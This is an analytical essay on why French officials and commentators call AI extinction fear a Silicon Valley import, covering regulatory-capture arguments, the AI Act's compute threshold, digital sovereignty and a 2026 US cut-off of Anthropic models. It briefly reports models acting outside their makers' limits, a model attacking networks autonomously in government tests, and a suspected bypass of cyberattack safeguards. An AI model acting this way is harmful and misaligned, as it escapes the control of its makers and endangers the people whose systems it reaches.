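The table also shows that Mistral's burden, as a share of budget, is about twice the giant's, while the start-up's is more than 300 times Mistral's. By Mensch's own reasoning, regulation that would have held Mistral back as a start-up now protects it from any new French company that fifteen people might found.

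A large company that can afford a safety rule still has to pay for it, so it comes out ahead only if the rule removes enough competition. For example, a rule might cost every developer €10 million a year and drive several small companies out of business. If those companies had combined sales of €100 million and the market leader took over all of them, it would earn an extra €50 million at the gross margin of about 50% that Mensch gave for AI services at scale, and end up €40 million better off. If they had sales of only €15 million, the leader would earn an extra €7.5 million and end up €2.5 million worse off.

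A leading AI company has a strong motive to use extinction talk to shut out competitors when small firms together take a lot of its business. The motive is weak when its serious competitors are other giants, and OpenAI's include Google, which can pay for compliance at least as easily as OpenAI can.

### What the AI Act's threshold caught

Lawmakers can deal with much of this problem by exempting small developers. The AI Act does this with a threshold for the computation used in training. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release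 their models openly can skip part of the documentation.

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had 7.3 billion parameters. To reach the threshold, Mistral would have had to train it on

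10^25 ÷ (6 × 7.3 billion) ≈ 228 trillion tokens,

which is about fifteen times as much text as Meta used the following year for its largest model, Llama 3.1. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25. When European negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, then, it caught the American leaders and left Mistral well below.

Mistral soon grew. In July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, which would cross the line at about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral didn't say how many it had used. If it used as many as Meta did for Llama 3.1, 15.6 trillion, the total was

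6 × 123 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 1.15 × 10^25,

just over the threshold. Llama 3.1 itself was at 3.8 × 10^25.

A company that trains a model this large has a substantial budget. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time for Llama 3.1, which implies about 8 million hours for a model at the threshold. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, one successful run would cost €16 million, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires specialists as well as lawyers, but even if it cost €3 million a year, that would be less than a fifth of the cost of the run. Mensch also told the inquiry that Mistral already had a team for safety and security.

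As chips get cheaper, the rules will gradually reach smaller companies unless the European Commission raises the threshold, which the Act allows it to do.

Mistral's actions in July 2025 don't quite fit either story. Mistral, Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML signed an open letter asking the Commission to suspend the AI Act for two years, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* reports. The same month, Mistral agreed to follow the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code too, and Meta refused. If American giants had put up these rules as a barrier against Mistral, we would expect Mistral to have refused the code and Meta to have signed it.

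### Yann LeCun and open models

Yann LeCun made this accusation well before Mensch's 2026 campaign. In October 2023, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that the companies calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Later that month he wrote on Twitter that Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were the ones doing the lobbying. He told Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition. Hassabis publicly disagreed.

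LeCun was mostly worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argues that if the law makes developers responsible for everything strangers later do with a model, few will give one away, and a handful of companies with closed models will control the technology. He thinks that would be the real catastrophe. His version of the charge has one advantage over Mensch's, which is that it can be true even if Hinton and Bengio are sincere, as long as they are useful to people who aren't.

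LeCun was defending his employer's strategy as well as a principle, since Meta was giving its Llama models away. In November 2025, as he was preparing to leave Meta, Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack organisations. An American senator reacted with alarm, and LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and hoped to regulate open models out of existence. He has kept the same view since leaving. By autumn 2026 he had founded a company, AMI Labs, and *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* still presents him as the champion of open source against Amodei, the advocate of strict regulation.

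His persistence is some evidence that he wasn't just speaking for Meta, though a new AI company would also prefer light rules.

LeCun's prediction has not come true so far. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #91* that by September 2026 AI service prices had fallen to record lows, partly because of open Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. LeCun could fairly answer that open models are still available because people like him fought rules that would have eliminated them. Whether that is right depends on what the rules were and who wanted them.

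### The fight over the AI Act in autumn 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI. It set strict requirements for a program that marked exams or sorted job applications, but had no specific rules for a general-purpose model that could do both. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament wanted to place duties on the developers of such models, and by October 2023 negotiators were moving towards heavier duties for the most powerful ones.

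France, Germany and Italy objected, and a negotiating meeting broke down on 10 November. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed that developers write codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, at first without penalties for breaking the codes. They argued that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Mensch was making the same argument in public.

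Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral and one of its early shareholders. In 2023 he warned that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. French critics of Silicon Valley often complain about people who move between technology companies and government, and O was a clear French example.

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, said it was normal for Mistral to lobby, but that the company was defending its business and not the general interest. Breton can't easily be accused of serving Silicon Valley's interests, since in May he had told Altman that there was no point in attempting blackmail, after Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act.

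Nobody knows how much Mistral's lobbying mattered. The French government already feared that Europe would fall behind, and Germany and Italy took the same position although they had no obligation to Mistral. Germany did, however, have its own AI start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It kept the codes as a way for developers to show that they comply, but backed them with binding duties, the heavier of which apply above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Three days later, Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France eventually dropped its opposition, and the member states approved the text in February 2024.

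Extinction played a fairly small part in this fight. Some supporters of the stricter rules worried about catastrophic risks, but many thought it unfair that a small company using a model should have all the legal duties while the model's developer had none. That is also a competition argument, but unlike Mensch's, it supports the stricter rules. If the developer doesn't test the model, every start-up that builds a product on it has to do more of the testing itself.

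### What the American companies asked for

Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. He called regulation essential and proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models. Economists have long been suspicious of licences, because an established firm that helps design one can make it very hard for newcomers to get. But OpenAI also wrote that month that companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits, which weakens the claim that it wanted to shut out small competitors.

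OpenAI was less keen on rules that were about to become law. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2022 it had told them that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI's position on the central question, whether general models should face strict duties, was much the same as Mistral's a year later.

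The pattern was similar in California, where in 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group very critical of the big technology companies, points out that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Anthropic hesitated, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain.

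No small company spends $100 million on training one model, so SB 1047 would have been almost useless for shutting out small competitors. OpenAI's opposition looks more like ordinary dislike of costs and liability. Anthropic's cautious support is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic and spared nearly every smaller firm. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic may have wanted to please its safety-minded employees and customers, which would also be self-interested but wouldn't keep anyone out of the market.

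Mensch's defenders could argue that small companies grow into large ones, as Mistral's experience with the European threshold shows. A company that hopes to catch up will eventually have to cross the same threshold, and the leaders will already have compliance teams. This is probably the best argument for treating even these rules as a barrier, but the cost of the safety tests is unlikely to stop a challenger that can spend $100 million on a training run.

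In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Under Anthropic's bill, the companies that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this part because the wording wasn't precise enough.

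Overriding state laws would reduce Anthropic's costs, but it would reduce a start-up's costs by a larger share of its budget, for the reason Mensch gave when he complained to the inquiry about Europe's twenty-seven sets of rules. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with paperwork would therefore not have written this bill.

Other requests fit the accusation better because they would directly hurt competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI described the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged Washington to consider banning Chinese models, while Anthropic asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. But both companies mostly justified these requests by the rivalry with China, an argument an American firm can make without mentioning extinction.

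The AI Now Institute describes a different kind of capture, for which there is more evidence. It says most government safety work after the alarm of 2023 was voluntary and led by industry. For example, the British and American AI Safety Institutes worked with companies such as Anthropic and the training-data supplier Scale AI on how to test models. In this account, companies use the alarm to become indispensable advisers to the government, and then get rules that are too weak rather than too strict.

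If that happened, the usual French remedy of fewer rules for developers would make things worse. A government worried about this kind of influence should hire its own experts and write stricter rules.

Mensch made his remark about negligence a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. Regulatory capture is supposed to hurt a company's competitors, but cancelling a release hurts OpenAI itself and gives Mistral more time to catch up.

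### What the accusers stand to gain

Mistral's interests are just as easy to identify, since it is behind the leaders and needs to train larger models quickly. When Mensch announced in October 2026 that Mistral would catch up with the Americans within months, he also played down the apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). A compulsory slowdown would hurt any company trying to catch up, and it would be hard to explain to investors, who had just put €3 billion into Mistral at a valuation above €21 billion, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung.

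Mensch also uses fear to sell, though not fear of extinction. In the foreword to a set of policy proposals that Mistral AI published in April 2026, he warns that without action Europe risks surveillance, economic decline and "even the erosion of our democratic freedoms". A month later he told the inquiry that in two years it would be too late to invest, and that without investment France would become a vassal state. He may well be right, but Mistral sells European AI, so it benefits when Europeans are afraid of depending on American AI.

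Mistral has also asked for rules that would disadvantage its competitors. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its director of public affairs, told the same hearing that European governments should prefer European suppliers when they buy, and that the legal definition of a "sovereign" cloud should exclude companies under foreign control. She called the preference an imperfect way to create opportunities for European firms. Public bodies already provide about a fifth of Mistral's software revenue.

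These measures are a fairly pure case of a company asking the state to favour it over its competitors, though there are decent arguments for them and Mensch himself said that regulating for protection doesn't work. He has also made a more neutral proposal, reported by AFP, that companies selling AI models in Europe pay a levy to support culture. He would base the levy on revenue, so unlike a fixed cost, it wouldn't weigh more heavily on small firms.

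LeCun, Mensch and Cédric O, who made this accusation, were also members of France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which told the French in its March 2024 report not to be afraid of AI. The commission also included academics and a trade unionist, so it would be unfair to call the report Mistral's work. But if an American commission that included Altman and Amodei had concluded that the public should be terrified, French critics would have mentioned its membership.

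Mistral also has closer ties to Silicon Valley than its speeches suggest. Lightspeed, a Californian investment firm, led its first funding round in June 2023. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, led the second, which Mistral announced on 11 December, the day Macron criticised the AI Act. Mensch told the inquiry that venture capital funds owned less than 30% of the company. He said he would have gladly accepted European funds, but there weren't any, so part of the profit will go to the United States.

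A much smaller investment, €15 million from Microsoft, caused the most trouble. It was part of a partnership that Mistral announced on 26 February 2024, a few weeks after the member states had approved the AI Act. Microsoft would also offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said that European regulators had been played. They had nearly given up the rules to help a European champion, which was now doing business with OpenAI's biggest backer.

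The sum was less than 1% of Mistral's value at the time, about €2 billion, so it can't have bought much control. The closed model Mistral launched that day, Mistral Large, was more embarrassing, because the company had argued that strict rules would threaten open models.

By the summer of 2026, Mistral's dependence on American technology and its sales pitch were both more obvious. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, notes that the company relied on that technology to try to catch up with the leaders. The Next Web reported that when Washington cut off access to Anthropic's best models in June, Mistral's new head of marketing thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

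### The same argument in Silicon Valley

Andreessen made the capture argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea about alcohol prohibition from the American economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold alcohol illegally and didn't want legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are the chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want.

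This argument is more careful than the slogan about marketing fear, because it allows for sincere believers and explains why insincere people would side with them. But it assumes that the Baptists are wrong about AI, even though the original Baptists were right that drinking harmed people.

Andreessen had investments on both sides of the supposed regulatory barrier. Clarence-Smith mentions in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid* that Andreessen's firm has backed both OpenAI and Mistral. He has nevertheless backed his argument with money. In August 2025 his firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch a campaign fund of more than $100 million to support American politicians who oppose strict AI rules. If OpenAI's leaders were counting on regulation to protect them from competitors, Brockman was funding opposition to his own company's plan.

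American officials also made this argument. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. A year later he told technology companies to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were purely altruistic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fear. Constantin quotes both men alongside Mensch, whose complaint is nearly the same as theirs.

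Mensch could have thought of the idea without Andreessen or anyone else in California, as could the head of any company trying to overtake a larger one. But the charge of regulatory capture has had rich and powerful American supporters since 2023, and one of them, Andreessen, became a leading investor in Mistral six months after publishing it.

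## How digital sovereignty and distrust of American technology shaped the reading

Mensch, LeCun and Andreessen all stood to gain from the accusation of regulatory capture, but many French people with no such interest also found it plausible. One likely reason is that French politicians had already been warning about American technology companies for ten years when those companies began warning about AI.

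Those French warnings were about digital sovereignty, whose supporters rarely want complete self-sufficiency. In May 2026, Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that Europe obviously couldn't compete in AI without relying on foreign companies. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he wanted Europe to think about sovereignty as business people do, by asking what leverage it has. Cédric O gave the inquiry an example the next day, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026): American communications, including military ones, run through equipment made by Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, so the United States depends on other countries too.

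### From a digital colony to "silicolonisation"

The colonial comparison goes back at least to March 2013, when the centrist senator Morin-Desailly (2013) warned in *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?* that Europe was becoming a colony of the digital world. She meant that it was growing dependent on foreign powers, and that it risked underdevelopment because it might end up buying digital products without making any. She also worried about lost taxes, Europeans losing control of their data and the survival of a European spirit online.

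In September 2013, Morin-Desailly gave the closing speech at a symposium on cyber-defence. In *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe*, Morin-Desailly (2013) admitted that her report's title was a little provocative, but said that the colonisation was under way. Between the report and the speech, Edward Snowden had revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were getting from American technology companies, which made the title look less provocative.

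The disputes that followed were mostly about data and tax. The Cloud Act, an American law of 2018, lets investigators with a judge's authorisation demand data from an American company even when it keeps the data abroad, so a server in Paris may be within reach of an American court. In 2019 the French government chose Microsoft to host a national platform for health data, which led to years of argument. The same year France introduced a 3% tax on the French revenue of the largest digital companies, and Donald Trump threatened tariffs on French wine in return. In *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne*, the deputies Warsmann and Latombe (2021) argued that digital sovereignty should guide political decisions for the next decade.

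The philosopher Éric Sadin used the colonial image differently in *La silicolonisation du monde* (2016). He argued that Silicon Valley spreads a way of organising life in which companies collect data about everything people do and algorithms increasingly decide for them. He thought this colonisation needed no conquest because politicians and business leaders were eagerly inviting it in. Morin-Desailly's remedy was for Europe to have its own digital industry, but by Sadin's reasoning, a French Google run on the Californian model would be a more complete form of colonisation.

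The book gave French readers a way to think of ideas from Silicon Valley as a foreign power's exports, and fear of extinction later fit that description easily. It came out seven years before the appeals of 2023, so it isn't evidence of how people reacted to them.

### The inquiry of 2026

The parliamentary inquiry began because the Green group in the Assemblée thought Trump's second term had made France's digital dependence dangerous. The inquiry heard 112 witnesses, according to *Dépendances numériques*, published by the French defence site Theatrum Belli. The final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, by the Green deputy Chatelain (2026), estimates that French public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe and could already replace about €1 billion of it.

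Chatelain also describes how Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services and to means of payment after Washington imposed sanctions on him. French politicians' worry that America could cut people off therefore has a precedent.

In the title of her chapter on AI, Chatelain warns of a "perte définitive de toute maîtrise", a permanent loss of all control. She mostly means that France could lose control to American and Chinese companies, whereas someone who works on AI safety would take the phrase to mean machines that nobody can stop. She also discusses that problem, writing that AI agents raise the question of human control because nobody can predict what the underlying models will do.

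These two meanings are easy to confuse. Replacing every American model with a French one would solve France's problem of dependence, but a French model that deceived its users would be no easier to control than an American one. A politician who has spent years on sovereignty may hear a warning about controlling models as a poor description of dependence, and so dismiss it without looking at the evidence.

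Sovereignty politics could lead to the import claim in at least four more specific ways, and each predicts something different.

### Protecting a national champion

If French officials dismissed extinction risk to protect Mistral, they should oppose rules that bind Mistral and welcome rules that bind only its American competitors. Their scepticism should also have started around April 2023, when Mensch and his partners founded the company.

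O's views on regulation fit the sovereignty explanation quite well. He told the inquiry that the EU's two recent laws on digital platforms, which he had negotiated as a minister, were excellent. Those laws are strictest with the platforms that have the most users, most of which are American. But he said it made no sense for the AI Act to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, a criterion that could bring Mistral under the rules. He would have accepted strong duties for companies with huge numbers of users. That would suit Mistral, since Chatelain cites a survey in which about 22 million people in France use ChatGPT and 4 million use Mistral's assistant.

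The French government also seemed to choose its rules by the nationality of the companies they would affect. *The New French Way of AI Policy*, a commentary from the time of the Paris summit, welcomed France's apparently sincere turn against over-regulation. But it noted reports that France wanted to extend one of the platform laws, the Digital Markets Act, to AI. It suggested protectionism as one explanation, since the Act would restrict American companies that control access to a market.

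O also had an argument that doesn't depend on Mistral. He thinks the law should deal with what people do with a model, since even a powerful one might only study clouds for the weather service or suggest cat videos. He borrowed an example from the French engineer Luc Julia, who says that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. The comparison has another problem. A hammer's maker knows what it can do, whereas AI companies often discover a model's abilities only after training it. This is a reason to test the most powerful models before anyone has chosen a use for them.

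He also got the law wrong when he told the inquiry that a company needs authorisation once its training passes a certain level of computing power. The AI Act only requires the company to notify the European Commission. But he evidently doesn't oppose every rule that would cost him money. He regretted that Europe had delayed strict rules on AI for children, even though his new company sells AI products for children's education.

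The prediction about timing fails because French scepticism predates Mistral. Ganascia published his book against the Singularity in 2017, six years before Mistral existed, and O says his views on Europe's fear of innovation haven't changed "d'un iota" since he was a minister. Mistral may still have given the government a stronger reason to act on this scepticism during the negotiations of autumn 2023.

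The state also owns shares in Mistral through the public investment bank Bpifrance. Chatelain complains that the state attached no conditions to this investment, and she criticises Mistral for lobbying against a bill on AI and copyright. So even people who want France to have its own AI companies don't always side with Mistral.

A national champion like Mistral benefits from playing down AI's dangers when the proposed remedy is regulation, but it benefits from warnings about them when the remedy is its own product. In May 2026 Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, warned that AI would soon uncover a large number of old software flaws and that successful attacks would increase. Its recommendations, which Chatelain quotes, included more computing power for companies like Mistral to build European defences.

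### Distrusting a message because of who sends it

A second possibility is that the French discount these warnings because they come from American companies. If so, they should more readily believe a similar warning from someone else. They should also discount good news from American companies. If they discount only the warnings, it would seem that they just dislike the conclusion.

O gave the inquiry a small example of this distrust when he said the European Commission had rushed to regulate large AI models after "la lettre d'Elon Musk", his name for the pause letter of March 2023. Russell and Bengio also signed it, and naming it after them would have made it sound like a warning from scientists. O's account of the timing is also doubtful. EU governments had already agreed in December 2022 that some of the AI Act's duties should apply to general-purpose systems, although the special rules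 for the most powerful models came later.

The inquiry's treatment of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, is a better test. Mensch dismissed the alarm about it as marketing, telling the deputies that such abilities had been growing predictably for six months at every company and that Mistral's models could find all the flaws Mythos was said to have found. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, was more careful, noting that his agency had no access to the model and relied on indirect accounts. He thought Mythos could help a human attacker but couldn't carry out a whole attack by itself.

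Chatelain corrected him in her report. She cited tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which found that an early version of Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. A French politician writing about the dangers of foreign technology thus accepted an alarming claim about an American model because the evidence came from a source with no commercial interest.

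Chatelain is just as cautious about optimism, and warns readers not to take AI companies' growth forecasts as fact, because the companies use them to raise money. She then devotes several pages to the possibility that AI investment is a bubble.

French officials have been less consistent. The International AI Safety Report came from outside Silicon Valley, but the organisers of the Paris summit gave it little attention, which suggests that distrust of American companies is not the whole explanation.

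### Competing with London and Washington for the agenda

France might also have played down extinction risk because Britain and the United States had made it the main subject. If so, French officials would sign international texts on the danger while trying to change the topic, and would suspect that safety measures served American power. They would also lose interest in opposing the subject once London and Washington dropped it.

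Pouget made the best case for this explanation in a July 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He thought France emphasized openness and innovation at least partly to oppose the way Britain and the United States were turning AI into a security issue. Macron has long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. He had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, well before the Bletchley Park summit, so he can't have started the policy to oppose Britain's approach.

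Pouget also illustrates the suspicion with an American executive order that required companies renting out computing power to tell the government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The French AI commission called this an attempt to slow down foreign competitors, help economic espionage and strengthen American domination. The United States also made its own AI companies report on their most powerful models, but this doesn't seem to have convinced the commission. Its suspicion had some basis, since a list of foreigners training large models would be useful to a government that wanted to hold them back.

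He thought the French message could appeal to many countries whose main worry is missing out on AI. South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of the smaller summit it held in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusion as themes. But he warned that France would have to persuade others that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies, and that denying the risks wouldn't be enough. He suggested France offer its own account of the risks, including concentrated power, disruption to jobs and the loss of languages and cultures.

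This explanation fits events after January 2025 less well. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. If France had mainly wanted to oppose Washington, it now had a reason to take up AI safety. Instead, at the Paris summit three weeks later, the French hosts and Vance both played it down. Three weeks is too short to redesign a summit, but French ministers didn't take up the cause in the following months either.

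Britain's behaviour fits better. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text didn't deal properly with national security. France and Britain were competing over what these summits should be about, which helps to explain what French diplomats emphasised. But this competition is a poor explanation of why a journalist at Blast or a trade union magazine would dismiss the danger, since neither was organising a summit.

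### A wider anti-Americanism

The last explanation is that French people on both left and right dislike American power and therefore reject an American fear. If so, their hostility should cross party lines and extend to American products and American optimism. It should also be fairly steady, because a general dislike of America doesn't depend much on who is president.

Concern about digital dependence crosses party lines. Chatelain is a Green, and the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, is a centrist. The radical-left deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin questioned Mensch about foreign money in French data centres, and the far-right Rassemblement National added its own contribution to the report. Publications as different as *Blast* and *Causeur* have also described the fear of AI through the behaviour of people in Silicon Valley.

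But French people are very fond of American technology. In the survey Chatelain cites, 48% of people over 12 use generative AI, and 79% of those users use ChatGPT. The elite uses American technology too. O remarked during his hearing that the Assemblée nationale itself was using Zoom, and Doctolib, the French company that millions of people use to book medical appointments, keeps its data on Amazon's servers. People can resent a company whose products they find convenient, but a country with a general aversion to America would not behave this way.

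The hostility has also varied over time. Latombe writes in his foreword to the report that he had tried to raise the alarm for more than six years and felt like Cassandra, the prophetess nobody believed. He regrets that most politicians took an interest only in the age of MAGA, Trump's political movement, and complains of a naive belief that an ally is the same as a friend. O also said that the European debate was progressing mainly thanks to Trump. Both men describe a reaction to the American government's actions, which is easier to justify than a prejudice.

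Mensch told the inquiry that Americans like to say Europe has lost because bureaucrats in Brussels regulate what they can't invent. He thinks Europeans have come to believe this story themselves, and he called that "une forme de colonialisme". Yet he agrees with much of the story, since he complains about the same regulations. He uses "colonialism" to describe an American idea that discourages Europeans, whether or not it is partly true. People who call the fear of extinction a Silicon Valley import treat that fear in much the same way.

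French critics are also willing to accept reassurance from American companies, such as Huang's from Nvidia or LeCun's while he was at Meta. Consistent anti-Americanism would have led them to question the commercial interests of Nvidia and Meta too.

### When Washington cut off Anthropic's models

Mensch told the inquiry on 12 May 2026 that anyone who uses AI in essential services must make sure that nobody can cut off access, and that the question was not theoretical. O said the following day that the American government could choose to "éteindre la lumière" (turn out the light). On 12 June it did something close to that when it used export controls to demand that Anthropic bar foreigners from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers, including Americans, and restored access on 1 July.

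As Anthropic understood it, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the safeguards were very strong and that many users had complained about how much they blocked. But it conceded that someone would probably find a general way around them eventually.

French commentators mostly discussed who had power over whom. Atlantico's *Néo-féodalisme planétaire* (2026) asked whether states or technology companies were now stronger, and presented Anthropic as having tried to resist the American government in the name of ethics. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) argued that the American laboratories' recent discovery of their own dependence on Washington mattered more than Europe's dependence. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis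 all called for cooperation between democracies. The article attributes these calls to the laboratories' need for a world market, since a government that can stop foreign sales threatens the revenue that justifies their spending.

In September, *Le Grand Continent* published *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay on technological sovereignty by the legal scholar Anu Bradford that opened with the same episode. Bradford, who is not French but wrote the essay during a fellowship in Paris, called the episode further proof that the United States was unreliable. She rejected both total sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal.

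Chatelain, whose committee adopted her report a week after the models came back, called the cut-off a mark of hostility. Anthropic had been about to share Mythos with 150 organisations in more than 15 countries so that they could find flaws in their own systems. But Chatelain also wrote that no safeguard can guarantee that people won't use these models, or a European one, for attacks. She therefore wanted Europe to have its own AI for cybersecurity, with extremely strong control over how companies develop it.

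The episode strongly supported the case for digital sovereignty. Two witnesses had warned that Washington might cut off access to American technology, and within about a month it had. The episode was much weaker evidence for the claim that existential risk was an idea imported from Silicon Valley. The fear took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that American companies used fear only to sell their products.

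A suspicious French reader could argue that the danger was a pretext, because Washington's demand covered only foreigners even though an American criminal could get around the safeguards the same way. That is a fair point, but export controls apply to foreigners by design, so the government may have used them because they were the quickest legal tool it had. The models' quick return doesn't settle the question, because we would expect it whether Anthropic had fixed a real problem or Washington had only wanted to show who was in charge.

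### Germany, the United States and Québec

Comparing France with places where sovereignty politics is weaker also helps show how much it matters. If the same scepticism is common there, French-style sovereignty politics can't be necessary for it.

Germany shares some of this politics and launched a European cloud project, Gaia-X, with France in 2020, but the German version is milder. During O's hearing, Chatelain described a dispute over SecNumCloud, the French security label for cloud services. France judges whether a service is sovereign by the nationality of the company and of its capital, while Germany would let in more suppliers from outside Europe. Countries that rely on American military protection have good reason to be less critical of American technology. O recalled a European minister who told him that America's nuclear umbrella protected eastern Europe, and that they could talk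 about European sovereignty once France offered the same protection.

Germany joined France in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch has published a detailed version of the argument that existential risk is a distraction. Both positions can therefore arise without France's level of concern about sovereignty. But Germany, like France, had an AI start-up to protect, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of sovereignty politics from that of protecting a national champion.

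The United States is a clearer case, because nobody in Washington worries about depending on American technology. American sceptics are still easy to find, and they can make every part of the French case except the complaint that the fear of extinction from AI is foreign. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, said that big companies were spreading this fear because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, an accusation nearly identical to LeCun's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that treating it as a future superintelligence leads to bad policy.

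Québec differs from France in the opposite way. It speaks French, depends heavily on American technology and has a long-standing sovereignty movement, though that movement is directed at the rest of Canada. Yet Montreal is home to Bengio and his institute, Mila, which publicised the pause letter. This suggests that the French language and dependence on American companies are not enough to produce the claim that existential risk is an imported idea.

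But most of the evidence for strong concern in Québec comes from this one group of researchers, and one famous scientist can greatly influence a small place. Montreal also has sceptics, including Leroux and Larivée. It had no equivalent of Mistral to defend in 2023, because the Californian company ServiceNow had bought its best-known AI start-up, Element AI, in 2020. Québec may differ from France because of Bengio, because it has no national champion or for some other reason, and we can't tell which from a single case.

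It is even harder to say how much sovereignty politics adds in France. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of French officials and 50% of American ones dismiss extinction risk. If the Americans' reasons all apply equally in France, sovereignty explains at most 20 points of the French figure. But American officials may have reasons of their own, such as wanting to protect the world's largest AI companies. If those reasons account for 30 of the American points, French officials without sovereignty politics might be at only 20%, and sovereignty would explain 50 points.

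An experiment within France would be more informative, but nobody appears to have run one. Researchers could give French officials and journalists the same warning about loss of control, telling half that it came from an American company and half that it came from a French public laboratory. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second took it seriously, the stated source would account for the difference of 20 percentage points. A third group could be told that the warning came from an American university, which would show whether people distrust Americans or only companies.

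## The danger itself seen as coming from American companies

People can distrust American AI companies without thinking the companies exaggerate the danger. Suppose a foreign firm owns a chemical plant upstream from a French town and tells the council that the plant has leaked ten times this year. One councillor suspects the firm of wanting to sell water filters, so he guesses there were three leaks. Another thinks the firm is careless and admits only what it can't hide, so she guesses thirty. They distrust the firm equally, but he wants to ignore it and she wants to send inspectors.

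The import claim resembles the first councillor's view, since it treats the fear of AI as American and discounts it. During 2026 French ministers came much closer to the second councillor's view, which treats the hazard itself as American. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The most capable AI models sometimes act outside the limits their makers set.
2. American companies make most of these models, and haven't secured them as well as they promised.
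3. The models can do damage in other countries, whose governments have little control over the companies.
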